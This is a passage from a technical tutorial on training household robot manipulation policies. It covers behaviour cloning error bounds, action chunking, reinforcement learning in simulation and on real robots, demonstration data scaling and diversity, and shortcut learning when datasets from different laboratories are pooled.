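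This is compatible with the bound from Ross and colleagues, which starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from a number of demonstrations and show that a good training method can do better than the older reasoning suggested. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, consulting the expert interactively can't improve on this result. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloned policies did no worse relative to their demonstrators as the task got longer.

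These assumptions are hard to meet with a household robot. An operator standing in the kitchen may leave a cup alone because its owner has just said she is still drinking from it. No policy that receives only camera images can reliably copy that decision. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

### Why continuous actions are harder

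A cloned policy can reproduce a chess move exactly, but it can't match a joint angle to the last decimal place. If every difference counts as a mistake, an arm's error rate ε is close to 1. The cloning bound for 200 steps is then close to 40,000, which is too loose to be useful because a rollout's total loss can't exceed 200. An arm's performance depends on how large each deviation is and whether it grows.

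Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the demonstrator moves smoothly and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away on its own. For example, a deviation of 1 mm that grows by 5% per step reaches 11 mm after 50 steps and 13 cm after 100, which takes two seconds at 50 commands a second.

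The proof relies on something the demonstrations leave out. Suppose the demonstrator never strays to one side, so the recordings don't reveal how the system would respond there. A simplified version has a deviation x that changes at each step according to

next x = ±1.05x + correction

The policy has no information about whether the sign is plus or minus. A correction of −1.05x removes the deviation at once if the sign is plus, but more than doubles it at every step if the sign is minus. With no correction, the deviation grows by 5% per step either way. No correction proportional to x works for both signs. The full proof uses a two-dimensional version in which both possible systems are stable on their own, but imitating the demonstrator closely makes at least one of them unstable.

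Simchowitz and colleagues ran several learning methods on a simulated system built to be difficult in this way. As training went on, a cloned policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while its rollouts got worse. Over long rollouts, even random commands did better than the learned policies. A developer who chooses a policy by its prediction error, as in step 4 of behaviour cloning, can miss this kind of failure because only rollouts reveal it.

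Nobody knows how often real arms run into such conditions. Foster and colleagues found no such growth in a simulated walker, which also has continuous actions. The exponential result for stable systems applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and are either deterministic or equally noisy in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that demonstrations with enough natural spread around the usual path can prevent the problem. But if the physical system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from narrow demonstrations can rule out the problem.

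### What predicting several actions at once changes

Many modern policies, including π0.7, output action chunks. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the robot carries out all k predicted actions before it takes a new observation. They also tried a smoother variant that makes a new prediction at every step and averages the overlapping chunks.

Zhao and colleagues argue that chunking helps because the robot makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to drift. A robot that decides once every 25 steps makes only eight decisions in a 200-step rollout. This argument is incomplete, because if one wrong action makes the whole chunk wrong, a chunk of 25 may be wrong up to 25 times as often as a single action. The cloning bound then gives 8² × 0.025 = 1.6 bad chunks, or 40 bad steps, which is the same as without chunking, so chunking must help in some other way.

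Zhang and colleagues offer a better explanation. A robot arm usually has a low-level controller that pulls it towards each commanded position. While the arm executes a chunk, which is a fixed list of positions, the controller damps small deviations. A slightly wrong policy that took a new observation at every step would react to each deviation and might amplify it. They proved that, with long enough chunks, the error in the robot's path stays within a fixed multiple of the policy's error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks can be fairly short. In a simulated tool-hanging task, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they executed slightly longer chunks.

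This works only if the robot carries out the predicted chunk, so the proof does not cover a policy that predicts 25 actions, executes one and then predicts again. The system must also be stable while it follows a fixed list of commands, which is reasonable to assume for an arm that tracks positions but not for one that balances a tray.

Chunking also helps with pauses. If an operator hesitates over a cup, the images before and after the pause look the same, and a policy that predicts one action at a time may stay frozen. A chunk can contain both the pause and the movement that follows it.

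Longer chunks of uninterrupted movement reduce the drift caused by the policy's own errors, but they also delay the robot's response to a hand in the way. A builder who lengthens the chunks therefore needs a separate way to interrupt them.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

A robot can also learn without demonstrations, by practising in a simulator:

1. Engineers build a simulator of the robot and its surroundings and calibrate it against measurements of the real ones.
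2. They write a reward.
3. The policy makes a large number of simulated attempts, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.
4. Engineers test the policy on the real robot, improve the simulator where the two disagree, and train again.

Reinforcement learning in simulation lets the robot make mistakes, such as smashing glasses, without hurting anyone. It needs a good simulator and a reward that captures what people want, and the reward may be misspecified. The robot may find effective movements that no operator would have shown it, or awkward ones like those of the simulated hammering robot. A typical failure is a policy that exploits the simulator's inaccuracies. For example, a two-fingered grip on a wet plate may hold only because the simulated plate is less slippery than a real one.

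The usual defence is domain randomisation, in which engineers randomly vary the simulator during training so that the policy can handle the real world as one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures to train a network to locate objects. On real images, the network was accurate to 1.5 cm, even with distracting objects and partly hidden targets, and a robot could use it to grasp objects in clutter.

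*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the reasoning mathematically. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimises

the average, over x and e, of loss(o(x, e), y)

where y is the correct answer. If y doesn't depend on e, a network does best by ignoring e. The engineer has to know which properties are irrelevant, though. If the engineer randomises the colour of a hob ring while the correct action stays the same, the policy learns to ignore the colour, including the red glow that shows the ring is hot.

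Engineers can randomise physical properties too, such as mass and friction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes refining this method by adjusting the ranges until simulated behaviour matches real behaviour, and by gradually making the simulated conditions harder. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers often give the policy a memory. The robot can then work out from its last few movements that the floor is slippery and adjust, rather than relying on a single way of moving that is tolerable on every floor.

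Simulation has worked better for walking than for handling objects, probably because the unknowns in walking are easier to list. The manufacturer knows the weight of each leg and the strength of each motor. The feet touch the ground in a few places, and engineers can describe much of the remaining uncertainty with a few numbers for friction, slope and load. The reward is also fairly simple, since a computer can easily tell whether the robot has moved forward or fallen over.

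A kitchen robot handles objects that its developers didn't make, and some are hard to simulate. Zhao and colleagues give the example of prying open the lid of a condiment cup. The lid bends and is touched at several points, so simulating it accurately enough for planning would take significant research for that one task. It is much simpler to use demonstrations to train a policy that responds to visual feedback. Randomisation can't make up for physics that the simulator leaves out, so if the simulated lid is rigid, varying its friction won't make it bend.

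The division has exceptions. In 2018 OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a robot hand to turn an object in its fingers. But a single known object is much easier to simulate than the contents of a family's sink.

### Reinforcement learning on real robots

Practice on a real robot avoids the simulator's errors because the robot handles real plates. But every attempt takes time, and somebody usually has to judge the result and reset the scene, so developers rarely start from scratch. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, training on each of five tasks begins with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person corrects the robot with a hand controller while it practises.

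Amin and colleagues describe a larger study by Physical Intelligence. They trained π∗0.6, an earlier model than π0.7, with a method that they call RECAP:

1. Pre-train the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target task.
2. Run the policy on the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct it.
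3. Train a second network, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success.
4. Use the value function to label each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold set for that task. Corrections by people always count as good.
5. Retrain the policy on all the data with these labels as an extra input. When the robot goes to work, ask for good actions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 if necessary.

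The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for a successful finish and a large penalty for a failure. Suppose the value function estimates that 1,000 steps remain. Fifty steps later it estimates 920, so the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps and its actions score +30. If the robot had dropped the cup and the estimate had risen to 1,050, the score would have been −100. The policy can learn from bad attempts as well as good ones because the labels distinguish them.

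The researchers tested the method on a fixed robot with two arms and three cameras. In three of the experiments they describe how much practice the robot had:

| Task | Practice per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts within 200 seconds | 300 attempts on four robots, no corrections | Over 90% success, and 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assemble, label and stack a box within 600 seconds | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour, with about 90% success at folding and labelling |
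| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

The T-shirt experiments show that the improvement doesn't depend on corrections. The collar experiment is especially relevant to safety because it started from a position where the earlier policy often folded the shirt the wrong way, and trial and error almost eliminated that fault without any new demonstrations.

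On two harder tasks, making a double espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers measured with button-up shirts. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The baseline was the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so practice plausibly caused the gains, although the company ran the tests itself and its raters judged success.

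Practice didn't improve every measure in every round. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round before doubling. The learning method also matters. With the same data, neither of two established reinforcement learning methods came close to RECAP on the laundry task.

At a 90% success rate, the robot fails one attempt in ten, twice the rate that the illustrative kitchen specification allows. A more serious concern is that the reward counts only success and time, so a robot that swings a knife quickly past somebody scores better than one that waits for the person to move. A company that used this reward in a kitchen would have to tell its raters to mark such attempts as failures, and raters can only do that for dangers that arise during practice. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system still relies on people for labels, corrections and resets. They also describe its exploration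 as naive, because it finds new solutions mainly through random variation in the policy and human help.

Smaller studies show similar gains. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The gains were uneven, with success rising from 33.3% to 83.3% on a cup task but reaching only 48.9% on pushing a T-shaped block. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises recent systems that combine reinforcement learning with human help for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the robot sees. A robot that has practised hundreds of times at one table may be very reliable there and still fail when the lighting changes.

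### Matching the method to the task

Behaviour cloning is the sensible way to start training the kitchen robot, because people can easily show it how to clear a table. Corrections in a test kitchen can then teach it to recover from its own mistakes. It makes sense to use practice with a reward to make the robot faster and more reliable with plastic cups and plates, but not with knives or medicine, where even a few failed attempts could hurt someone. If the robot also has legs, its developers could use simulation to teach it to walk and demonstrations to teach it to handle objects.

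The first thing to ask about any part of a job is what would happen if the robot got it wrong a hundred times while learning.

| Method | Choose it when | It needs | Behaviour to expect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | People can do the task well through the robot, and failed practice would be costly | Good demonstrations with some natural variation | Close to the demonstrators' technique and pace | Drifts into situations that nobody demonstrated |
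| Correction during attempts | The cloned policy nearly works and its mistakes are recoverable | An attentive operator and a safe place to run an imperfect policy | Like cloning, with better recoveries | Copies uneven corrections; lacks examples of the worst moments |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | Engineers can simulate the physics and compute success, as in walking | An accurate simulator, well-chosen random variation and a sound reward | Robust within the simulated range, sometimes with odd technique | Exploits errors in the simulator or the reward |
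| Reinforcement learning on a real robot | The robot already succeeds fairly often, and failures are cheap and easy to judge | Hundreds of attempts per task, and people to score attempts and reset the scene | Faster and more reliable at whatever people score | Neglects anything that the score leaves out |

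## Collecting training data: variety, quantity and quality

The kitchen robot starts with behaviour cloning, so its builders need demonstrations. Suppose they can collect 1,600 recordings of someone putting a cup in the dishwasher. They could make them all in a test kitchen, or make 50 in each of 32 homes. The robot will work in kitchens that appear in neither dataset, and the evidence suggests that recording in 32 homes would prepare it better for them.

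### Many rooms, few recordings in each

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 rollouts on real robots to find out how much each kind of data helps. They recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that tracks its own position, so they could work in ordinary rooms without bringing a robot. About 90% of the recordings were usable. Collecting varied data with robots is much slower. According to *HubEgo-100K*, 50 people took 12 months to record the 350 hours of DROID, a robot dataset that covers 564 scenes.

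Most of the experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mat, facing forwards. The researchers trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 rooms, objects or room-object pairs, and tested them only in rooms or with objects that were not in the training data. Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task, and these were scaled to a score between 0 and 1. The researchers chose at random which of several policies controlled each rollout, so testers had less chance to favour one.

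The gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law:

gap ≈ β × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of training rooms, objects or pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results.

| What varied in training | Gap when pouring water | Gap when placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, all in one room | 0.825 × n^(−0.703) | 0.826 × n^(−0.697) |
| Rooms, all with one object | 1.180 × n^(−0.844) | 0.827 × n^(−0.466) |
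| Both, with a different object in each room | 1.068 × n^(−0.579) | 1.263 × n^(−0.683) |

For the mouse task, when both vary, doubling the number of rooms multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.683), or about 0.62. Halving the gap takes 2.8 times as many rooms, whether the score goes from 0.80 to 0.90 or from 0.90 to 0.95. Each further improvement therefore requires far more rooms than the last.

Lin and colleagues calculated that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 rooms, each with its own object, but they did not test the prediction. The same calculation for pouring water gives about 3,200 rooms. These forecasts are fragile because each curve was fitted to six points, none beyond 32 rooms. The formula also implies that the gap to a perfect score can shrink to zero, but some errors may remain however many rooms the data covers.

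Extra demonstrations in the same room stopped helping fairly soon. With 8, 16 and 32 room-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. In a larger dataset, with four objects in each of 16 rooms, performance levelled off at 800 demonstrations, and several thousand more made little difference. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over more rooms still helped.

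Extra objects help mainly when few rooms are available. In the pouring task, a policy trained in one room scored 0.14 with one object and 0.36 with four. With 16 rooms, the scores were 0.74 and 0.73, so bringing more bottles to each room did not help.

The researchers therefore recommend recording in as many rooms as possible, with a different object in each and about 50 demonstrations per room. They collected data this way in 32 rooms and added two tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both new tasks in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar rooms, the robot succeeded in 85% of attempts at pouring, 92.5% at placing the mouse, 87.5% at folding and 90% at unplugging.

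A 90% average can hide poor performance in a particular room. The standard deviation between rooms ranged from about 10 to 19 percentage points, and a family needs the robot to work in its own kitchen. Each policy also did only one task, with one type of gripper, and the researchers expect more delicate tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per room.

The recipe also depends on a vision network already trained on a large collection of images. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the robot data, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Data from 32 rooms was enough to adapt a network that already recognised objects, but far too little to train a new one.

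### What data from other tasks adds

A builder can also start from a policy that has learned many other tasks. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute tested whether this helps in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They call a policy pre-trained on many manipulation tasks a large behaviour model. Theirs learned from almost 1,700 hours of data: about 1,150 hours from the public Open X-Embodiment collection, 468 from the institute's own two-armed robots, 45 from people operating simulated robots and 32 from hand-held grippers.

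The researchers compared this model, with and without fine-tuning, against policies trained from scratch on one task. They ran 1,800 rollouts on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The real-world comparisons were blind and in random order, with matched starting conditions. Small robot experiments often can't separate a real improvement from luck, and the researchers could detect many of the effects only because they ran so many rollouts.

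In difficult settings where the surroundings varied, fine-tuning the pre-trained model on a new task took a fifth to a third as much data as training from scratch. Performance also rose steadily with the amount of pre-training data.

Pre-training helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks already in the pre-training data, the fine-tuned model was clearly better than the single-task policy on three under normal conditions and on ten under distribution shift. The real-robot results were more mixed, with the fine-tuned model clearly better on two of three tasks under normal conditions and in two of five comparisons under shift.

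Without fine-tuning, the pre-trained model beat the single-task policy on three of the 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and lost on four. On real robots, it never did clearly better, and it did worse in three of eight comparisons. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that the model responded too weakly to written instructions. After the evaluations, they also found an error in how they had scaled the pre-training data, which may have lowered the model's scores.

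A model with a good average can still do poorly on individual tasks. The fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time at turning a simulated cup upside down, and in 89 of 200 rollouts the robot never left its starting position. A builder who adopts a pre-trained model therefore has to test every task separately.

This study reduced the number of demonstrations needed per task at fixed robot stations. That doesn't mean the kitchen robot could learn from a third as many kitchens. Lin and colleagues varied the rooms, while the Toyota group varied the tasks, so multiplying the two reductions together would be guesswork.

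### Different situations and different techniques

A dataset can also vary in how people do the task. One operator may reach for a cup from above, and another from the left. If nothing in the image or instruction indicates which route to take, the policy may blend these two good routes into a bad one that hits the cup.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, developed a way to measure variety of movement separately from variety of situation. They take only the parts of each recording in which the gripper travels freely, and reduce each path to 50 evenly spaced points. They then shift, rotate and rescale the paths so that all end at the same target and cover the same distance. Two identical reaches to cups in different places now look the same, but a reach from above still differs from one from the side. Geometric entropy is

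H = ln d + ln V

V is the total variance of the aligned paths. The effective number of independent directions in which they vary is d = exp(−Σ p ln p), where each p is one direction's share of the variance. Doubling either d or V adds 0.69 to H.

In simulation, the researchers made a motion planner pass through a point on a circle above the target. When the circle had no width, H was 2.90. With the widest circle, H rose to 3.67 when the point was chosen at random for each demonstration, but only to 3.00 when every demonstration took the same long detour through one fixed point.

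For policies trained from scratch in simulation, a moderate amount of variety often improved success, but more variety reduced it. The best level of variety was lower with more demonstrations. On a real robot arm, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety for each of three tasks. Success at stacking cubes peaked at an H of about 3.3, while success at opening a drawer and at putting a toy in a basket only fell as variety increased. The same happened when they fine-tuned π0.5, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on simulated cube stacking.

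Luo and colleagues explain all of this by "task mastery". They argue that seeing more routes helps a policy that can barely do the task, but only harms the performance of one that can already do it. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because they don't measure mastery directly. They suggest estimating it from the success rate of a policy trained on consistent demonstrations, which means training that policy first. Although they describe the rise and fall as consistent, only one of the three real tasks showed it.

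In *DiscoDemo*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with the π0.5 finding. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to find several successful ways to do each of four tasks, then fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,000 of the resulting demonstrations. On a real robot, success averaged 78%, compared with 39% for the best alternative source of data. Each real-robot figure comes from 20 attempts per task with one trained policy, but the simulated results also favour this data, at 62% against 40%.

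The type of variety probably explains much of the difference. Luo and colleagues added detours that served no purpose, whereas Park and colleagues rewarded their generator for variety only when it finished the task. Their generator could also react as the scene changed. Coverage across the whole dataset was more closely associated with success than was the number of different solutions from one starting position. Even so, average success peaked at an intermediate level of variety.

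For the kitchen, this suggests changing the scene often and asking operators to use one technique unless the scene calls for another. An operator might lift every cup by the rim unless it is upside down. The small natural differences between repetitions should stay in the data, because they help a cloned policy correct its deviations.

The standard technique should also tolerate errors. In one of Toyota's simulated tasks, every demonstration moved a coaster by pushing on its side, which works only if the gripper is at nearly the right height. Barreiros and colleagues give this as one reason the success rate was low.

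### Where to put the cameras

Extra cameras add variety without requiring more demonstrations, because each demonstration produces several sets of images. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded simulated tasks with a front camera and up to four others, each 15 degrees away from it. The policy received one randomly chosen view at a time during training, so the robot needed only one camera afterwards.

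With 25 demonstrations of a task called Square, success rose from 26% with one camera view to 42% with five. Doubling the demonstrations to 50 with a single camera also gave 42%. But the cameras had to be fairly close together. With 25 demonstrations, adding one camera above and one to the side gave 24%, slightly below the 26% from a single camera, probably because those images looked too different from the ones the robot would use.

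The extra views also protect against small changes in camera position. A policy trained on one view moved a can successfully in 54% of attempts, but in only 5–7% when the camera was moved 15 degrees to either of two other positions. A policy trained on five views succeeded in 66–77% of attempts from those two positions. Both were among its training views, so this result doesn't show how it would perform with the camera in a new position.

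A smaller test with a real arm pouring from a teapot gave similar results. With 50 demonstrations, training on two views instead of one raised success from 70% to 85%. With 25 demonstrations, it raised success only from 45% to 50%.

The kitchen robot carries its cameras, so its view changes whenever it parks at a different distance or angle from the table. The builders should record from several parking positions and place any extra cameras within the range of positions the robot will use.

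### Successful recordings can still teach bad habits

Task success is a weak test of a demonstration's quality, but many datasets use it to decide which demonstrations to keep. When Park and colleagues trained their generator without a safety penalty, only 31% of its successful banana-moving attempts passed their physical checks, which covered unwanted contact and how far the bowl moved. For one peg-insertion task, only 24% passed. Filtering out the attempts that failed cut unwanted contact in the exported data by more than half for the banana task and by over 95% for the peg task.

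Human demonstrations have similar problems. Some of the policies that Park and colleagues trained on modified human recordings took a needlessly roundabout path to the banana, apparently copied from the people. If operators have different habits, the policy may also blend incompatible ones. A short written guide helps, for example one that requires operators to carry every knife by the handle with the blade pointing down.

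Hesitation, which can make a cloned policy freeze, is harder to deal with. Trimming every pause with software would also remove those the specification requires, such as when an operator stops because a hand has entered the workspace. Someone has to mark the pauses that have a reason before the rest are trimmed.

Demonstrations also often lack recoveries, as in the coffee recordings at Encord, and varying the demonstrations doesn't fully make up for this. Park and colleagues added corrective data to both their narrow and their varied datasets, using DAgger in one test and noise injection in another, and success improved in every case. Operators can collect some of this data without waiting for a policy to fail, by starting a recording with the cup already on its side or the gripper just short of the handle.

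Dangerous situations are missing from training data because nobody should put a child beside a moving robot arm to get a recording. Builders can stage these scenes with a child-sized dummy, a blunt knife and empty pill packets, but a policy may learn to stop only for that particular dummy. Using several dummies, and adults' hands at different heights, makes this less likely. Even then, the recordings only give the policy examples to copy, so the robot still needs a separate way to detect people.

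### Measuring and pruning a dataset

Once a dataset exists, builders can look for recordings that add little. Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, present a method called FAKTUAL that does this without training a policy:

1. Turn each demonstration into a path made of the robot's positions, its actions and a numerical summary of each camera image.
2. Compare every pair of paths and give each pair a similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common.
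3. Put the similarities in a table, K, with one row and one column for each of the n demonstrations. Compute the eigenvalues λ of K/n and the entropy H = −Σ λ ln λ.
4. Build up a smaller dataset by repeatedly adding the demonstration that raises H the most.
5. Fill the last 10–50% of the places with recordings chosen to be as far apart as possible, so that unusual ones have a chance of selection.

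The quantity exp(H) is the effective number of different demonstrations. Four recordings that have nothing in common give 4, and four copies of one recording give 1. Two pairs of duplicates have eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which gives 2.

On three of four real tasks, a policy trained on a selected subset of the data did better than one trained on all of it. In one of these tasks, the operators had placed a marker on the robot's left too often, and the selection evened out its positions. Each reported success rate is the best from 20 saved versions of the policy, so it is probably higher than a builder would get from a single version.

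FAKTUAL measures the variety of demonstrations, not their quality. In simulated comparisons, it did worse than most methods that judge quality or use the robot's own rollouts. One of these is CUPID, which estimates how individual demonstrations influence the policy's results. Such methods require more resources because they need a trained policy and test runs. Sirigiri and colleagues expect quality-based pruning to do better when a dataset mixes good and bad demonstrations. All of their own demonstrations were successful.

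The method misses some differences that matter in a kitchen. It failed to distinguish five lighting conditions, probably because the image summaries discarded overall brightness. Its comparison of paths ignores speed, so a movement with a long pause can look the same as one without. Geometric entropy has the same limitation because it resamples each path by distance. Selecting for variety can also leave too few similar examples to learn from, and on harder tasks with small datasets it sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

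Pruning for quality carries a different risk, because a filter that selects for typical, predictable movements could throw away the few recordings in which the arm stops for a person's hand. Builders should keep every recording that demonstrates a requirement in the safety specification and prune only the rest. They can also keep flawed recordings and label them by quality, as Physical Intelligence does for π0.7.

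### A collection plan for the kitchen robot

The illustrative specification allows one unfinished clearing in 20. Suppose a clearing involves 12 objects and the robot handles each one correctly 90% of the time, about the rate Lin and colleagues achieved in new rooms. It would then finish 0.9¹², or 28%, of clearings. To finish 95%, it would need to handle 99.6% of objects correctly.

More kitchens alone are unlikely to achieve this. If we treat the mouse-task score as a success rate and extend the power law far beyond the data, the robot would need about 4,000 kitchens. Allowing retries takes much less effort. If the robot can retry once after a failure, with the same 90% chance of success, it handles 99% of objects and finishes 89% of clearings. With two retries per object, it finishes about 99%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and do no damage, so it applies to a missed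 grasp but not to a dropped glass. Even with that limit, it is a good reason to include recoveries in the plan from the start.

| Recordings | Number | How to make them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clearing | 5 skills × 32 kitchens × 50 = 8,000 | Use each family's own dishes, and leave phones, homework or half-full cups on the table in half of the recordings |
| Recoveries | 5 skills × 32 kitchens × 10 = 1,600 | Start from missed grasps, tipped cups and badly placed plates |
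| Dangerous situations | 4 hazards × 32 kitchens × 10 = 1,280 | Stage a reaching child, broken glass, medicine among the dishes and a hot pan |

The five skills are loading dishes, loading cutlery, loading pans, scraping food into the bin, and opening and closing the dishwasher. At 30 seconds each, the 10,880 recordings would take about 91 hours, or 100 if a tenth are unusable. The figures of 32 kitchens and 50 demonstrations come from the scaling study. The figures of ten are guesses that a pilot would have to correct.

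The builders can make most ordinary recordings with a hand-held gripper, which is easy to carry from home to home. Teleoperating the real robot is better for recording the dangerous situations, because its stopping distance and its view of an approaching person matter there. The builders should also find eight more kitchens and keep them out of training, so they can test the policy somewhere new.

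The builders can test the plan before they collect all the data. After the first 16 kitchens, they can train policies on 4, 8 and all 16, run each policy in the kitchens set aside for testing, and plot the gap between its score and a perfect 1 on logarithmic scales. They need real rollouts because Lin and colleagues found that prediction error on held-out recordings often didn't match performance. If the score is 0.69 with eight kitchens and 0.80 with 16, the gap is shrinking by about a third with each doubling, and 32 kitchens should give roughly 0.87. If the gap has stopped shrinking, the builders should watch the failed rollouts before they book more homes. If the robot repeatedly fails after a missed grasp, for example, they would have reason to use the remaining hours to record recoveries.

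## Combining datasets without teaching false cues

The kitchen plan yields about 100 hours of recordings. The obvious way to get more is to add data that other laboratories have already collected, and according to the power law for environments, the extra rooms should help. But each laboratory tends to record its own tasks with its own robot and camera, so a policy trained on the combined data can learn to act on the camera angle instead of the instruction.

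Suppose one laboratory films from the left while its operators load cups, and another films from the right while its operators throw away food scraps. In the pooled data, the camera angle predicts the task as reliably as the instruction does. Behaviour cloning trains the robot to predict the recorded actions, so the robot may learn to use the camera angle as a shortcut instead of following the instruction. If a family's robot then films from the left and somebody asks it to throw away the scraps, it may load a cup.

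### A pool of 60 datasets

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a pool of over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Policies trained on data from nine robot arms could do better than policies trained only on data from the robot under test.

O'Neill and colleagues only partly standardised the datasets they combined. They took one camera view from each dataset but did not align the cameras' positions. Each action is seven numbers for the hand and gripper, but these numbers are positions in some datasets and velocities in others, so the same action can move two robots in very different ways. A policy has to recognise the robot from the image to produce sensible commands, so training probably encourages it to distinguish scenes by laboratory.

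In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went for a can of Coke. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection, Bridge, while the can task appears only in another part, RT-1.

To find out why, they measured the variety within 27 parts of the collection. They used pre-trained vision networks to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, and then calculated

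diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²)

over pairs of images a and b from the same part. The result is 1 if all the images are identical, and it rises as they become more different. The constant t sets how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. Every part was far less varied than standard image collections. Even DROID, with its hundreds of scenes, fell short by several orders of magnitude.

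The gaps between parts were also large. Images from different parts formed separate clusters, while those from different standard image collections intermingled. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one part, and only 3.7% of pairs of parts shared any task. These counts probably overstate the separation, because two laboratories can word the same task differently. Xing and colleagues found that the instructions were fairly similar across parts, since most laboratories record robots picking things up and putting them down.

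This combination of similar instructions and very different images may encourage shortcuts. In a simple linear model whose weights all start at zero, doubling the distance between two datasets' viewpoints makes the first training step move the model roughly twice as far towards using the viewpoint. The researchers suspect that large networks also learn the bigger difference first, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

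False cues can also arise within a single laboratory. In one part of the collection, the background changed as people moved around, and these changes coincided with changes of task. In another part, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it gave the policy no false cue.

### How strongly a viewpoint predicts the task

The strength of a false cue can be expressed in bits. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the position of a cup, and v something that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. The entropy H measures uncertainty: a factor with one possible value has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally likely values has 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues use a normalised version:

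normalised mutual information = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

It is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two datasets that share no viewpoints and no positions, it becomes

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the sum of the entropies within the two datasets. The formula assumes that viewpoint and position are independent within each dataset and that both datasets contribute equally to training.

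If each dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the result is 4/4 = 1, so the viewpoint completely predicts the position. If each has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, C is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the result is 4/12, or about 0.33.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. The viewpoint always identifies which dataset a recording came from, so the mutual information before normalising is exactly 1 bit in both cases. That bit is enough to determine the cup's position when each dataset has only one. When each has four, it narrows eight possible positions to four, and the policy needs visual information about the cup to determine which is correct. Variety within each dataset makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it, so the datasets also need to overlap.

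Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the normalised value for overlapping datasets, but their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both. Suppose both datasets contain the same two viewpoints and the same two positions, but each has one viewpoint in 99% of its recordings and one position in 99%, and these differ between the datasets. The limit is then 0, but the actual value is 0.86, so adding a few recordings of the missing combinations is not enough.

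### Why training can leave the instruction unused

A similar calculation shows how little a policy may gain from reading its instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) both derive the inequality

H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The left side is the most that the instruction can improve the policy's predictions. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has the image. If a scene comes with one instruction 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, this uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. If the two instructions are equally common, it is 1 bit, and a policy that ignores them can have a much higher training loss.

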